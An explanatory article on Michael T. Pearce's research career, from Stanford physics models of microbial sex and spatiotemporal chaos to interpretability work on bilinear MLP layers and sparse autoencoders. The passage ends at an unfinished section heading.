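# Michael T. Pearce's career from physics research to mechanistic interpretability

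## Pearce's physics training and research on microbial evolution

Michael T. Pearce researches mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. He trained as a theoretical physicist and completed a PhD at Stanford University in 2019 with a thesis on microbial populations. By 2023 he was working in data science at Meta. In 2024 he moved into AI research through AI Safety Camp and MATS, two programmes that train people in AI safety research. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, mentored him at MATS that summer. Pearce has since joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he studies scientific models.

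Several academics share his name. The MATS alumni profile *Michael Pearce* connects the physicist with the interpretability researcher, since it mentions his Stanford doctorate on evolving populations, his work with Sharkey and his job at Goodfire. The University of Washington page *Michael Pearce (he/him)* is about a different person, a statistician who graduated in 2023.

A few terms from AI recur throughout his later work. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, a large set of numbers that determine what it computes. As the network processes an input, it produces other numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a standard part of such a network that multiplies its input by weights and applies a nonlinear function.

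Weights and activations mean little to a person reading them as raw numbers. Interpretability researchers therefore treat a set of activations as a point in a space with one axis per number, and look for features, which are directions in that space that seem to represent something a person can name. Pearce has worked both on networks whose weights are easier to read and on methods for sorting activations into features. ML Anthology's publication list, *Pearce, Michael T*, includes papers of both kinds from 2024 and 2025.

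### The Stanford doctorate

Michael Thomas Theodore Pearce earned his doctorate in Stanford's Department of Physics, according to the university's library record. His supervisor was Daniel S. Fisher, who spent three decades in condensed matter physics and has concentrated on biological questions since 2005, according to the National Academy of Sciences. In *Models of microbial dynamics*, Pearce (2019) presented two "physics-style toy models", one of ecological interactions between strains and one of genetic exchange. Neither the thesis record nor the MATS profile lists a degree from before Stanford.

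The work on genetic exchange also became a journal article, *Rapid adaptation in large populations with very rare sex* (Pearce and Fisher, 2019), which went online in December 2017. The article examines what microbes gain from sex when they mate very rarely. In an asexual population, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and only one lineage can win. Mating can combine both mutations in one genome. But if mating is rare, most potential partners are close relatives who gain little from mating with each other, and the size of the benefit is hard to work out.

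Their model has N individuals, each with two chromosomes. Helpful mutations occur at a fixed rate, and each adds the same small amount to a chromosome's fitness. Pairs of individuals mate at a low rate r and exchange whole chromosomes, so parents with fitnesses (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) produce offspring with (X₁, Y₂) and (X₂, Y₁). Nothing recombines within a chromosome, so an individual is fully described by the fitnesses of its two chromosomes.

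The speed of adaptation depended roughly on the ratio log(Nr)/log(N), where N is the population size and r is the mating rate, so even very small mating rates matter in very large populations. Keeping the ratio at one half requires a mating rate of 10⁻⁴ in a population of 10⁸, but only 10⁻⁶ in a population of 10¹². Unexpectedly, the population also oscillated between a phase in which mutation creates the fittest individuals and a phase in which mating does, and its average fitness jumped rapidly between the two. Pearce and Fisher suggested viruses as the most likely application. Influenza, for example, has a genome split into segments that can reassort when two viruses infect the same cell.

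### The puzzle of coexisting strains

The ecological half of the thesis led to Pearce's best-developed work in biology. Atish Agarwala, a fellow Stanford physicist, presented an early version at an American Physical Society meeting, titled *Stabilization of fine-scale host-pathogen diversity by spatiotemporal chaos*, with Pearce and Fisher as coauthors. The full paper came a year later, with Pearce and Agarwala as equal contributors.

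DNA sequencing had shown that a single sample of seawater can contain hundreds of strains of the plankton *Prochlorococcus*. These strains diverged over times far longer than the ocean takes to mix, so they must have been competing all along. In *Stabilization of extensive fine-scale diversity by ecologically driven spatiotemporal chaos*, Pearce, Agarwala and Fisher (2020) asked why the fittest strain had not eliminated the others.

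Ecologists have two standard explanations for how strains coexist. The first is that each strain has its own niche and so competes mainly with itself. This is plausible for different species, but much less so for hundreds of nearly identical strains living in the same water. The second, neutral theory, is that the strains are equivalent and their numbers drift through random births and deaths. But microbial populations are so large that this drift is far too slow, and even a tiny difference in fitness would outweigh it.

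The third possibility, and the one Pearce and colleagues pursued, is that the strains never settle down at all. They began from the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, the usual description of competing populations:

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ [ rᵢ(1 − nᵢ/κᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ nⱼ ]

Here nᵢ is the population of strain i, rᵢ its growth rate, κᵢ its carrying capacity and Wᵢⱼ the effect on it of another strain j. The term nᵢ/κᵢ is in effect a niche, because it makes a strain limit its own growth in a special way. Pearce and colleagues removed it and followed each strain's share νᵢ of a fixed total population:

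dνᵢ/dt = νᵢ [ sᵢ + Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ νⱼ − Υ(t) ]

The sᵢ are general advantages, which they mostly set to zero. The Vᵢⱼ are the differences that remain in how the strains affect one another, and Υ(t) is the average growth rate, subtracted so that the shares always add up to one. They drew the Vᵢⱼ at random from a bell curve centred on zero and controlled a single property, the correlation between the two directions of each pairing:

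γ = E[Vᵢⱼ Vⱼᵢ] / E[Vᵢⱼ²]

At γ = −1 the interactions are perfectly antisymmetric, so whatever strain i gains from strain j, strain j loses. Negative values of γ suit hosts and pathogens, because a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that thrives on a bacterial strain harms that strain by doing so.

### Runaway extinctions and the rescue by migration

In a single well-mixed population with γ exactly −1, a blooming strain causes the strains that do well against it to grow, and they push it back down. This "kill-the-winner" feedback keeps the population in permanent but bounded chaos. A strain survives if its bias ξᵢ, its average growth rate while rare, is positive, which is true of about half of the strains. In one simulation, 301 out of 600 persisted.

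This behavior depends on perfect antisymmetry, however. If γ is even slightly above −1, the push against a blooming strain is weaker, so blooms go higher and last longer. All the other strains then shrink for longer, fall to lower numbers and take longer to recover, which makes the next swings even larger. The fluctuations grow until they drive one strain after another extinct.

Pearce and colleagues then split the population into I identical islands and let individuals migrate between them at a low rate m. Migration adds the term m(ν̄ᵢ − νᵢ) to each island's equation, where ν̄ᵢ is the strain's average share over all islands. Migrants from other islands keep a rare strain near a minimum level, the "migration floor", of about m ν̄ᵢ/r̂, where r̂ is the typical size of the biases. As long as m is much smaller than r̂, the chaotic fluctuations on different islands become unsynchronized, so a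 strain that is collapsing on one island is usually blooming on another, and the bloom supplies the migrants. Even strains with a negative bias can persist this way, although they would quickly die out in a mixed population. Pearce and colleagues call this state spatiotemporal chaos.

They analysed it using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. The full set of equations is intractable, so the method follows a single strain and replaces all the others with a random, time-varying push on its growth rate and a delayed feedback, proportional to γ, from the strain's own past effect on the community. The statistics of the push must match the behaviour of the strains that collectively produce it, and this requirement determines the solution. In the solution, the logarithm of a strain's abundance wanders over a distance that grows as t^(2/3), faster than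 the t^(1/2) of an ordinary random walk.

The theory also yields the survival time. A strain dies out globally only if no island has a large bloom during the time the migration floor takes to sink below one individual. The islands are nearly independent, so the chances of such bad luck multiply, and the expected survival time grows exponentially with their number:

Tᵢ ~ exp( I / I_X(ξᵢ) )

The quantity I_X depends on the strain's bias and determines how many islands the strain needs to persist. Simulations supported this. In ten long runs with 100 starting strains, γ = −0.8 and 10¹³ individuals per island (roughly the number of bacteria in a human gut), the time until a given fraction of strains had disappeared rose exponentially with the number of islands. Ten islands were enough for most strains to persist over a wide range of conditions.

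With a billion individuals per island, the surviving fraction of strains stayed high over a broad range of migration rates but dropped when migration was very weak or very strong. At m/r̂ = 10⁻¹, the islands synchronised and much of the diversity vanished. At 10⁻⁷, the migration floor for a typical strain fell below one individual.

A snapshot of one island in this state shows a power law of abundances, with an exponent of one across the middle range, that is almost impossible to distinguish from the prediction of neutral theory. Denk, Martis and Hallatschek (2020) made this the main point of *Chaos may lurk under a cloak of neutrality*, a commentary in the same journal. They raised no real objection to the model, and Hallatschek had refereed the paper, so the commentary is hardly an independent test. They warned ecologists against inferring a mechanism from static counts. Distinguishing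 chaos from drift requires time series from several sites, and one thing to look for is unusually fast wandering of log-abundance.

### Adding evolution

The 2020 model brings all its strains together at once, but evolution adds them one at a time, and a new strain might well upset the balance. Mahadevan, Pearce and Fisher (2023) tested this in *Spatiotemporal ecological chaos enables gradual evolutionary diversification without niches or tradeoffs*. They studied the case they considered hardest for diversity, where evolution is so slow that the ecology settles completely before the next strain arrives. Pearce and Aditya Mahadevan, another Stanford physicist, contributed equally to the paper.

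Each simulation ran in long epochs on 40 islands. At the end of each epoch, the authors permanently removed the extinct strains and introduced one new strain, either unrelated to the residents or a mutant whose interactions had a correlation ρ with its parent's. They tracked how the number of surviving strains, L, changed with the number of attempted invasions, T.

Only about a fifth of the runs that started from 50 unrelated strains with γ = −0.8 gained diversity. The rest fell to a handful of strains and stayed low. In the runs that gained diversity, the number of strains, L, grew steadily by about 0.25 per attempted invasion, with no sign of a ceiling, because around 80% of newcomers established themselves and each of those eliminated 0.7 residents on average. Mutants gave similar results, with the fastest growth near ρ = 0.8 and a marked slowdown as ρ approached 1. The value of γ mattered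 more. Near −0.7, the islands could still support many strains, but evolution gradually reduced their diversity.

Mahadevan and colleagues then let some strains be better across the board, by drawing each strain's general fitness s from a distribution with scale Σ and a tail of the form exp[−(s/Σ)^ψ/ψ]. Everything hinges on how often exceptional strains turn up:

- With an exponential tail (ψ = 1), diversity levels off at about 0.7/Σ² strains. After that each successful invader replaces, on average, one resident.
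- With a thinner tail (ψ > 1), diversity keeps growing, but only as a power of log T. For a bell-curve tail (ψ = 2) the number of strains grows like log T itself, so doubling it means roughly squaring the number of attempts.
- With a fatter tail (ψ < 1), superior strains keep arriving and the community eventually crashes.

Diversification can therefore continue indefinitely only if the community is already diverse and large general improvements become scarce quickly enough. The authors said they did not know why small communities crash so readily. They also introduced each newcomer on every island at once, at a substantial abundance, because most real invasions would fail in the first few steps.

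### Objections and a rival explanation

eLife published positive reviews with the paper by Mahadevan and colleagues. Pankaj Mehta, the one referee who signed, called the underlying picture "interesting and compelling". The second referee questioned the central assumption of near-antisymmetric interactions. Such interactions make sense between bacteria and phages, but a real community of both has a block structure, with one kind of interaction within each group and another between them. The referee noted that the evolutionary model omits this structure, which could have a significant effect.

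There is no separate reply from the authors, but they concede much of the referee's point in their discussion section. They call the antisymmetric correlations "rather unnatural for multiple strains of a single species" and describe bacteria–phage models as the most interesting next step. They respond that the 2020 paper had already covered the block structure for communities without evolution. In that case, the mean-field behaviour is identical to that of the simpler model if bacteria and phages change at the same pace, and the authors expected only quantitative differences if they do not. This answers the referee on ecology, but the question about evolution remains open because the authors could point only to ongoing work on communities that evolve, in which the same phenomena appeared "only roughly and qualitatively".

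More recent work suggests that antisymmetry may not be necessary. In *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities*, Al-Hiyasat, Swartz and colleagues (2026) studied a network of patches in which species have random competitive interactions and environmental noise changes each species' growth rate independently in each patch. Dispersal alone supported only a few species unless the interactions were sufficiently antisymmetric, an exception they mention but do not explore. Noise alone reduced diversity. Every species survived when dispersal was combined with noise above a threshold. When dispersal is slow, fluctuations in growth rate of around 10% are enough.

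In 2020, Pearce and colleagues doubted that outside fluctuations, such as weather, would reliably sustain coexistence. They agreed that such fluctuations could cause the necessary blooms, but argued that only chaos from the strains' own interactions would adjust itself to a level that permits coexistence. They expected coexistence under external noise to depend sensitively on the parameters and to be "by no means assured". The 2026 results count against that expectation. The coexisting state occurs across a broad range of dispersal rates, and competition brings the effective growth rates to zero without fine-tuning. The state also seems easier to reach, since every newcomer established itself in a community that began with 16 species, whereas most of Mahadevan's runs from 50 strains collapsed.

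The two models compete only in part. Al-Hiyasat and colleagues gave all species the same basic growth rate, so their main result does not address the general fitness differences that were a serious problem in the 2023 paper. Both mechanisms rely on migrants from blooms elsewhere, and both could operate in the same ocean. Their predicted abundance distributions differ, with a power-law exponent of one in Pearce's model and more than two in the noise model, but the second figure comes from a calculation for fast dispersal, while Pearce's theory assumes slow dispersal. All three papers rest on mathematics and simulation and lack the kind of data Denk and colleagues asked for.

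### Meta

By the time the evolution paper appeared, Pearce had moved into industry. The accepted manuscript by Mahadevan and colleagues lists him at Meta Data Science in Menlo Park, California. The final version, dated 28 April 2023, lists Stanford as his affiliation and Meta as his present address. These entries place him at Meta in spring 2023 but do not show his start date, title or duties.

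## The move into interpretability and the work on bilinear layers

### From AI Safety Camp to MATS

Pearce's work on neural networks began at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that puts newcomers into small teams, each with a research lead. The camp's ninth edition ran from January to April 2024 with 159 participants and a staff of two, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

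He joined a project led by Alice Rigg, "Towards ambitious mechanistic interpretability". *AISC 2024*, a list of that year's projects, states its premise that interpretability must succeed ambitiously to be a plausible approach to AI safety. The nine team members worked on separate problems, and Pearce's was to reverse-engineer a network that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

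In June 2024, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg published *Weight-based Decomposition*. They wrote that the work had started at the camp and that a 2023 note by Lee Sharkey had inspired it. All three listed their affiliation as independent. Thomas Dooms had not been on the camp team, and a later paper lists him at the University of Antwerp.

Pearce worked with Sharkey in a MATS summer cohort of about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, which spent a ten-week research phase in Berkeley. The programme supported Pearce and Rigg while they worked on a longer version of the paper, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2025. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, and José Oramas of Antwerp joined as authors. The longer version, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), credits Pearce with most of the image analysis and Dooms with the language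 models and the code.

Pearce's reasons for leaving data science do not appear in the two papers or the MATS profile. The papers include an argument about AI safety, but he shares it with his co-authors, and it may not reflect his personal priorities.

### Sharkey's proposal

Language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. The attention layers pass information between words, and the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights. But an influential 2021 mathematical analysis of transformers left out the MLP layers because their nonlinear function made the algebra intractable.

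Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed replacing standard MLP layers with bilinear layers. A bilinear layer is an MLP layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input element by element, with no other nonlinearity. In a standard MLP layer, one input feature's effect on the output depends on all the other features at once, and no formula splits that dependence into parts. A bilinear layer's output is a sum over pairs of input features, so a researcher can study each pair separately and add up the results.

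Sharkey's main safety argument was that if a network can represent exponentially many features, nobody will ever list them all, but it might be enough to understand how a layer builds them from a smaller set. In the same way, a programmer can understand a program without running it on every input. Sharkey also hoped that researchers could predict some of a model's behaviour without running it.

The note included no experiments, and Sharkey called the part about building features speculative. But Noam Shazeer had already found in 2020 that, in language models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well as standard MLP layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use.

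### How the decomposition works

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Let w and v be the rows of W and V that belong to one output. That output is then

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ is the interaction matrix, which shows how much each pair of inputs contributes to the chosen output. Its entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ.

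Usually the interesting output is a direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and not a single entry. The interaction matrix for a direction u is a weighted sum of the matrices for the single outputs:

Q = Σₐ uₐ wₐvₐᵀ

The layer's output along u is xᵀQx.

Only the symmetric part of Q affects xᵀQx, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product and it makes no difference how Q divides the weight between them. To prove this, write Q as the sum of a symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, which is xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it must be zero.

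A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ of length one. Written in terms of these, the output along u becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector acts as a template. The input's match with each template is squared and multiplied by the eigenvalue, which sets the size and sign of that template's contribution to the layer's output. The contributions are added together, with no cross terms between templates. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that many terms, and keeping all of them reproduces the layer exactly.

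The smallest useful example has w = (1,0) and v = (0,1), so the output is x₁x₂. The symmetric interaction matrix has ½ off the diagonal and 0 on it. Its eigenvalues are +½, with eigenvector (1,1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1,−1)/√2. For x = (3,2), direct multiplication gives 6. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the squared projection of x onto its eigenvector and adding the results gives the same output, ½ × 25/2 − ½ × 1/2 = 6.25 − 0.25 = 6.

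### Handwritten digits

The June experiments used a small image classifier with one bilinear layer and a width of 300. For each digit, Pearce and colleagues took the direction that raises the digit's score, computed its interaction matrix and projected the eigenvectors back into pixels to view them as images. Many of the top eigenvectors looked like whole digits, and others looked like characteristic strokes. Keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

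The first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s. The classifier apparently corrected for this with a negative eigenvector that responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 does not.

The top eigenvectors were similar from one training run to the next, which suggests that they were not accidents of training. In the conference paper, Pearce and colleagues compared models of the same size over five runs. The eigenvectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the model's size.

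The weights also showed signs of overfitting, or learning quirks of the training images. Without noise during training, the eigenvectors had large values at the edge of the image, where digits almost never appear. Adding noise removed these values and, in the June paper, raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

In the later paper, the authors used the flaw to fool a classifier. They built a faint mask from the eigenvectors alone, without running the model. Adding the mask to an image pushed the classifier towards a wrong digit. One version changed only edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. The masks disrupted the classifier more than randomly shuffled copies did. This is better evidence than the pictures because it shows that the patterns affect what the classifier does.

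For another test, Pearce and colleagues used a puzzle that Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers in 2023. The task is to find the hidden rule by which a network labels digit images "true" or "false." Under the rule, an image is "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to label the images by the same rule and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture.

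The result is striking, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. A squared match is large for both a pattern and its opposite, so a single eigenvector can represent almost the whole rule. The authors also acknowledged that their method does not work on the original puzzle's network, which was not bilinear.

### Language models

The language model in the June paper had a single layer and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Some of its grammar could still be read from the weights. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest combinations for predicting a quotation mark were a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

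The method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. The digit classifier's labelled outputs provide one, but the middle layers of a language model have no labelled outputs. The conference paper took its directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary.

In a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after a negation. One latent, which they named "not-good", activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix works like an AND gate. A negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature together activate the latent, but either one alone has almost no effect.

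This is close to the x₁x₂ example, with negation as x₁ and negative sentiment as x₂. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature by itself matches both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution is larger. Predictions from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation, or 0.76 when counting only the cases where the latent was active.

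The authors say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also tested many latents in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted a latent's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most latents two eigenvectors brought the correlation above 0.75.

These figures include only inputs on which the latent was active, and the authors report that correlations are generally lower otherwise. The figures also depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of its quality hardly changed. The authors took this as a sign that the autoencoder was converging. The result also means a low correlation could reflect a poor autoencoder rather than a complicated layer.

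### The case for reading weights

Most interpretability research involves running a model on a large dataset and looking for patterns in its activations. According to Pearce and colleagues, this identifies which features are present but does not explain how a layer produced them. It can also miss behaviour that the dataset never triggers.

Researchers have little alternative to studying standard layers by running inputs through them. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) explained for a wider audience that the only way to find out what a ReLU will do is to give it an input. The interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, however, holds for every possible input.

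The safety argument in the conference paper depends on this difference. If a few eigenvectors account for most of a layer's behaviour, the remaining weights are still known, so it should be possible to calculate the most they could change the output. The authors wrote that researchers "could plausibly prove bounds" in this way, but they did not prove any.

The argument is strongest for the digit classifiers, where everything comes from the weights. In the deeper language models, the output directions come from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a dataset. Pearce and his coauthors list this dependence as a limitation. They can use their method to explain how a layer computes a latent, but they still need activations to find the latent.

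### Changing the architecture

Almost nobody uses bilinear layers, which is an obvious objection to this work. The papers' first reply is that switching to them reduces performance only slightly. In a comparison of small language models trained on TinyStories, the SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss (its prediction error) with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the losses were practically the same, at 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear model.

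The second reply is that developers could convert models that already exist. SwiGLU contains the function

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

with β normally set to 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, the function becomes a straight line, and the layer is bilinear. The researchers tried this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using a single graphics processor.

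In the June run, the converted model had a validation loss of 2.450 after 105 million tokens of further training, compared with 2.294 for the original model given the same training. After 500 million tokens, the converted model's loss had fallen to 2.354 and was still falling. The conference paper reported a separate run that lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens, trained for another 280 million, and ended with a gap of about 0.05.

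Conversion therefore takes little compute, at least for a model the size of TinyLlama, but analyzing the converted model does not explain the original. Pearce and colleagues warned that conversion might change the model's knowledge and circuits in ways they could not predict, and they recommended using the bilinear version itself. A company would have to deploy the converted model for the analysis to apply to the system people use. Neither paper reports decomposing the converted TinyLlama.

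Later researchers disagree somewhat about whether bilinear layers perform worse than standard ones. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes bilinear transformers as performing comparably to standard ones on language tasks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) states that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency. It proposes a different activation function, intended to match SwiGLU while keeping the readable weight structure. *CP-MLPs* (2026) is more theoretical and writes bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a shared notation, which makes it easier to compare what they can express. None of these papers makes the exact decomposition possible for an ordinary SwiGLU layer.

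### Mixed meanings and deep networks

An eigenvector does not always correspond to a single idea. In the June language model, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to "love to", which could precede many verbs, and to contexts about putting on clothes, where "swim" would begin "swimsuit". Because a squared match ignores sign, one eigenvector can also represent two opposite patterns, such as 1s that slant in different directions. And since all the eigenvectors of a matrix must be perpendicular, the method may have to split up overlapping features.

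The authors conceded this and suggested applying dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the weights themselves. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) took a related approach by applying bilinear structure to the autoencoder. A latent can then represent a curved or multidimensional shape in the activations, which helps with features that do not fit a single direction, and a researcher can read the shape's geometry from the autoencoder's weights. The method still learns from activations, so it is not the purely weight-based solution that Pearce and colleagues had in mind.

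Depth causes a more serious problem. To decompose a second layer, the June method treats each eigenvector of the later layer as an output direction for the earlier one and decomposes again, so the number of eigenvectors is the width raised to the power of the number of layers. Two layers of width 300 give up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each output, and six layers of width 512 would give about 10¹⁶. Pearce and colleagues said this approach was unlikely to be useful for large models, and their two-layer example was another digit classifier.

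The conference paper avoided the explosion by analysing one layer at a time, but it had to rely on sparse autoencoders. More recent work tries to analyse the whole network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* compares networks through the tensors (arrays of weights with more than two dimensions) that describe them. A deep network's full tensor can be too large to write down, but it breaks up into smaller tensors, one for each layer. This makes some calculations about the whole network feasible without listing every eigenvector. Understanding what the network has learned is harder, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) still ranks interpretability as the second least developed use of tensor methods, ahead of only tokenization, the step that splits text into pieces.

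### Extensions and a challenge

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, they built bilinear agents for four simple video games. The agents matched and sometimes outperformed similar agents with ReLUs.

In one game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that tests what information a model's activations hold, to detect cheese at one position. They then used eigenvectors to trace the probe's main direction back to patterns in an earlier layer. One pattern responded most strongly at the cheese, and another suppressed responses elsewhere. But the main direction accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% took 16 directions.

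Some of their deletion experiments are less informative than they look. The agent recovered its full performance when the researchers kept only the top two eigenvectors for each output channel. But the interaction matrix of a single channel comes from just two weight vectors, as in the x₁x₂ example, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both removes nothing. The result for the layer that chooses the agent's actions is more informative. Many eigenvalues there were large, but keeping only one eigenvector per action still preserved a success rate of nearly 100%.

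In *Structure is not mechanism* (2026), Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares raise a more general doubt about judging importance from weights. They examined 22 text and genomic models with ordinary gated layers. In each model, they picked an output row with unusually high activations and calculated a matrix similar to Pearce's interaction matrix. They measured how far a single direction dominated the matrix, then deleted the row to see how much the model's performance dropped.

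The two were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Some deletions slightly improved the model, while one increased its loss by nearly 700%. The matrix's overall size was not a reliable guide either. In the genomic model DNABERT-2, deleting either of two rows alone raised the loss by about 0.02 or less, but deleting both raised it by 2.04.

This does not refute the bilinear papers. The layers in the study contain an extra nonlinearity, so the matrix only partly describes them. The study also addresses a different question, since an output with a few dominant eigenvectors is easy to describe but not necessarily important to the model. Pearce and colleagues used eigenvalues to rank the contributions to one output, and for digits they checked the ranking by deleting the small contributions. Their language results are based on correlations with activations. The findings of Tzanakakis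 and colleagues are a good reason to run deletion tests there too, including tests that remove several components at once.

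## Testing what sparse autoencoders find

Pearce also co-authored two papers about sparse autoencoders, which the bilinear analysis of language models had relied on. Both papers bear on whether an autoencoder's latents are the basic units of a model's computation or partly reflect how researchers train the autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these features, so it has many more latents than there are activations to reconstruct.

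An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each latent has its own column in the matrix D, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's activation, plus a constant c. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

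‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many latents. Raising λ makes the description sparser and less accurate. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The researcher also chooses the number of latents, or dictionary size, which affects what the SAE finds. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features".

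Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be divided into smaller ones.

### Moving latents between autoencoders

The team trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each SAE used about 35 to 44 latents per input on average. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. Either the larger SAEs described the same features more finely, or they had features that the smaller ones missed.

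To find out, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

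Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They counted a GPT-2 latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one cut the error by almost 10%. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure" and has no close match in the smaller dictionary. On inputs that activate it, the error was 3.29 for the smaller SAE and 2.52 for the larger one. On other inputs the gap was narrower, with errors of 2.70 and 2.23.

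Two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, gave similar results, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4. The threshold is therefore a rule of thumb that needs adjusting for each model.

Similar directions also do not guarantee similar behaviour. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In the GPT-2 SAEs, similarity in direction and similarity in activation agreed well when cosine similarity was above 0.5, but many novel latents may fall below that. The drop in error is better evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, because it does not depend on the sorting rule.

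### Splitting latents with a meta-SAE

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents even if the model doesn't represent "blue square" as a single feature.

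To look for such mergers, they trained a second autoencoder, the meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction using about four meta-latents from a dictionary of 2,304.

One of the original latents responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt that latent's direction from meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into meta-latents for sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R, among others.

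As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

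Leask and Bussmann contributed equally to the paper, which does not describe the other authors' individual contributions. Pearce probably worked mainly on the meta-SAE. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask credited themselves with the original stitching work, which they did in interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's MATS group. The workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), added Nanda, Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and Noura Al Moubayed as authors, but not Pearce.

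### Does splitting a latent show that it was not basic?

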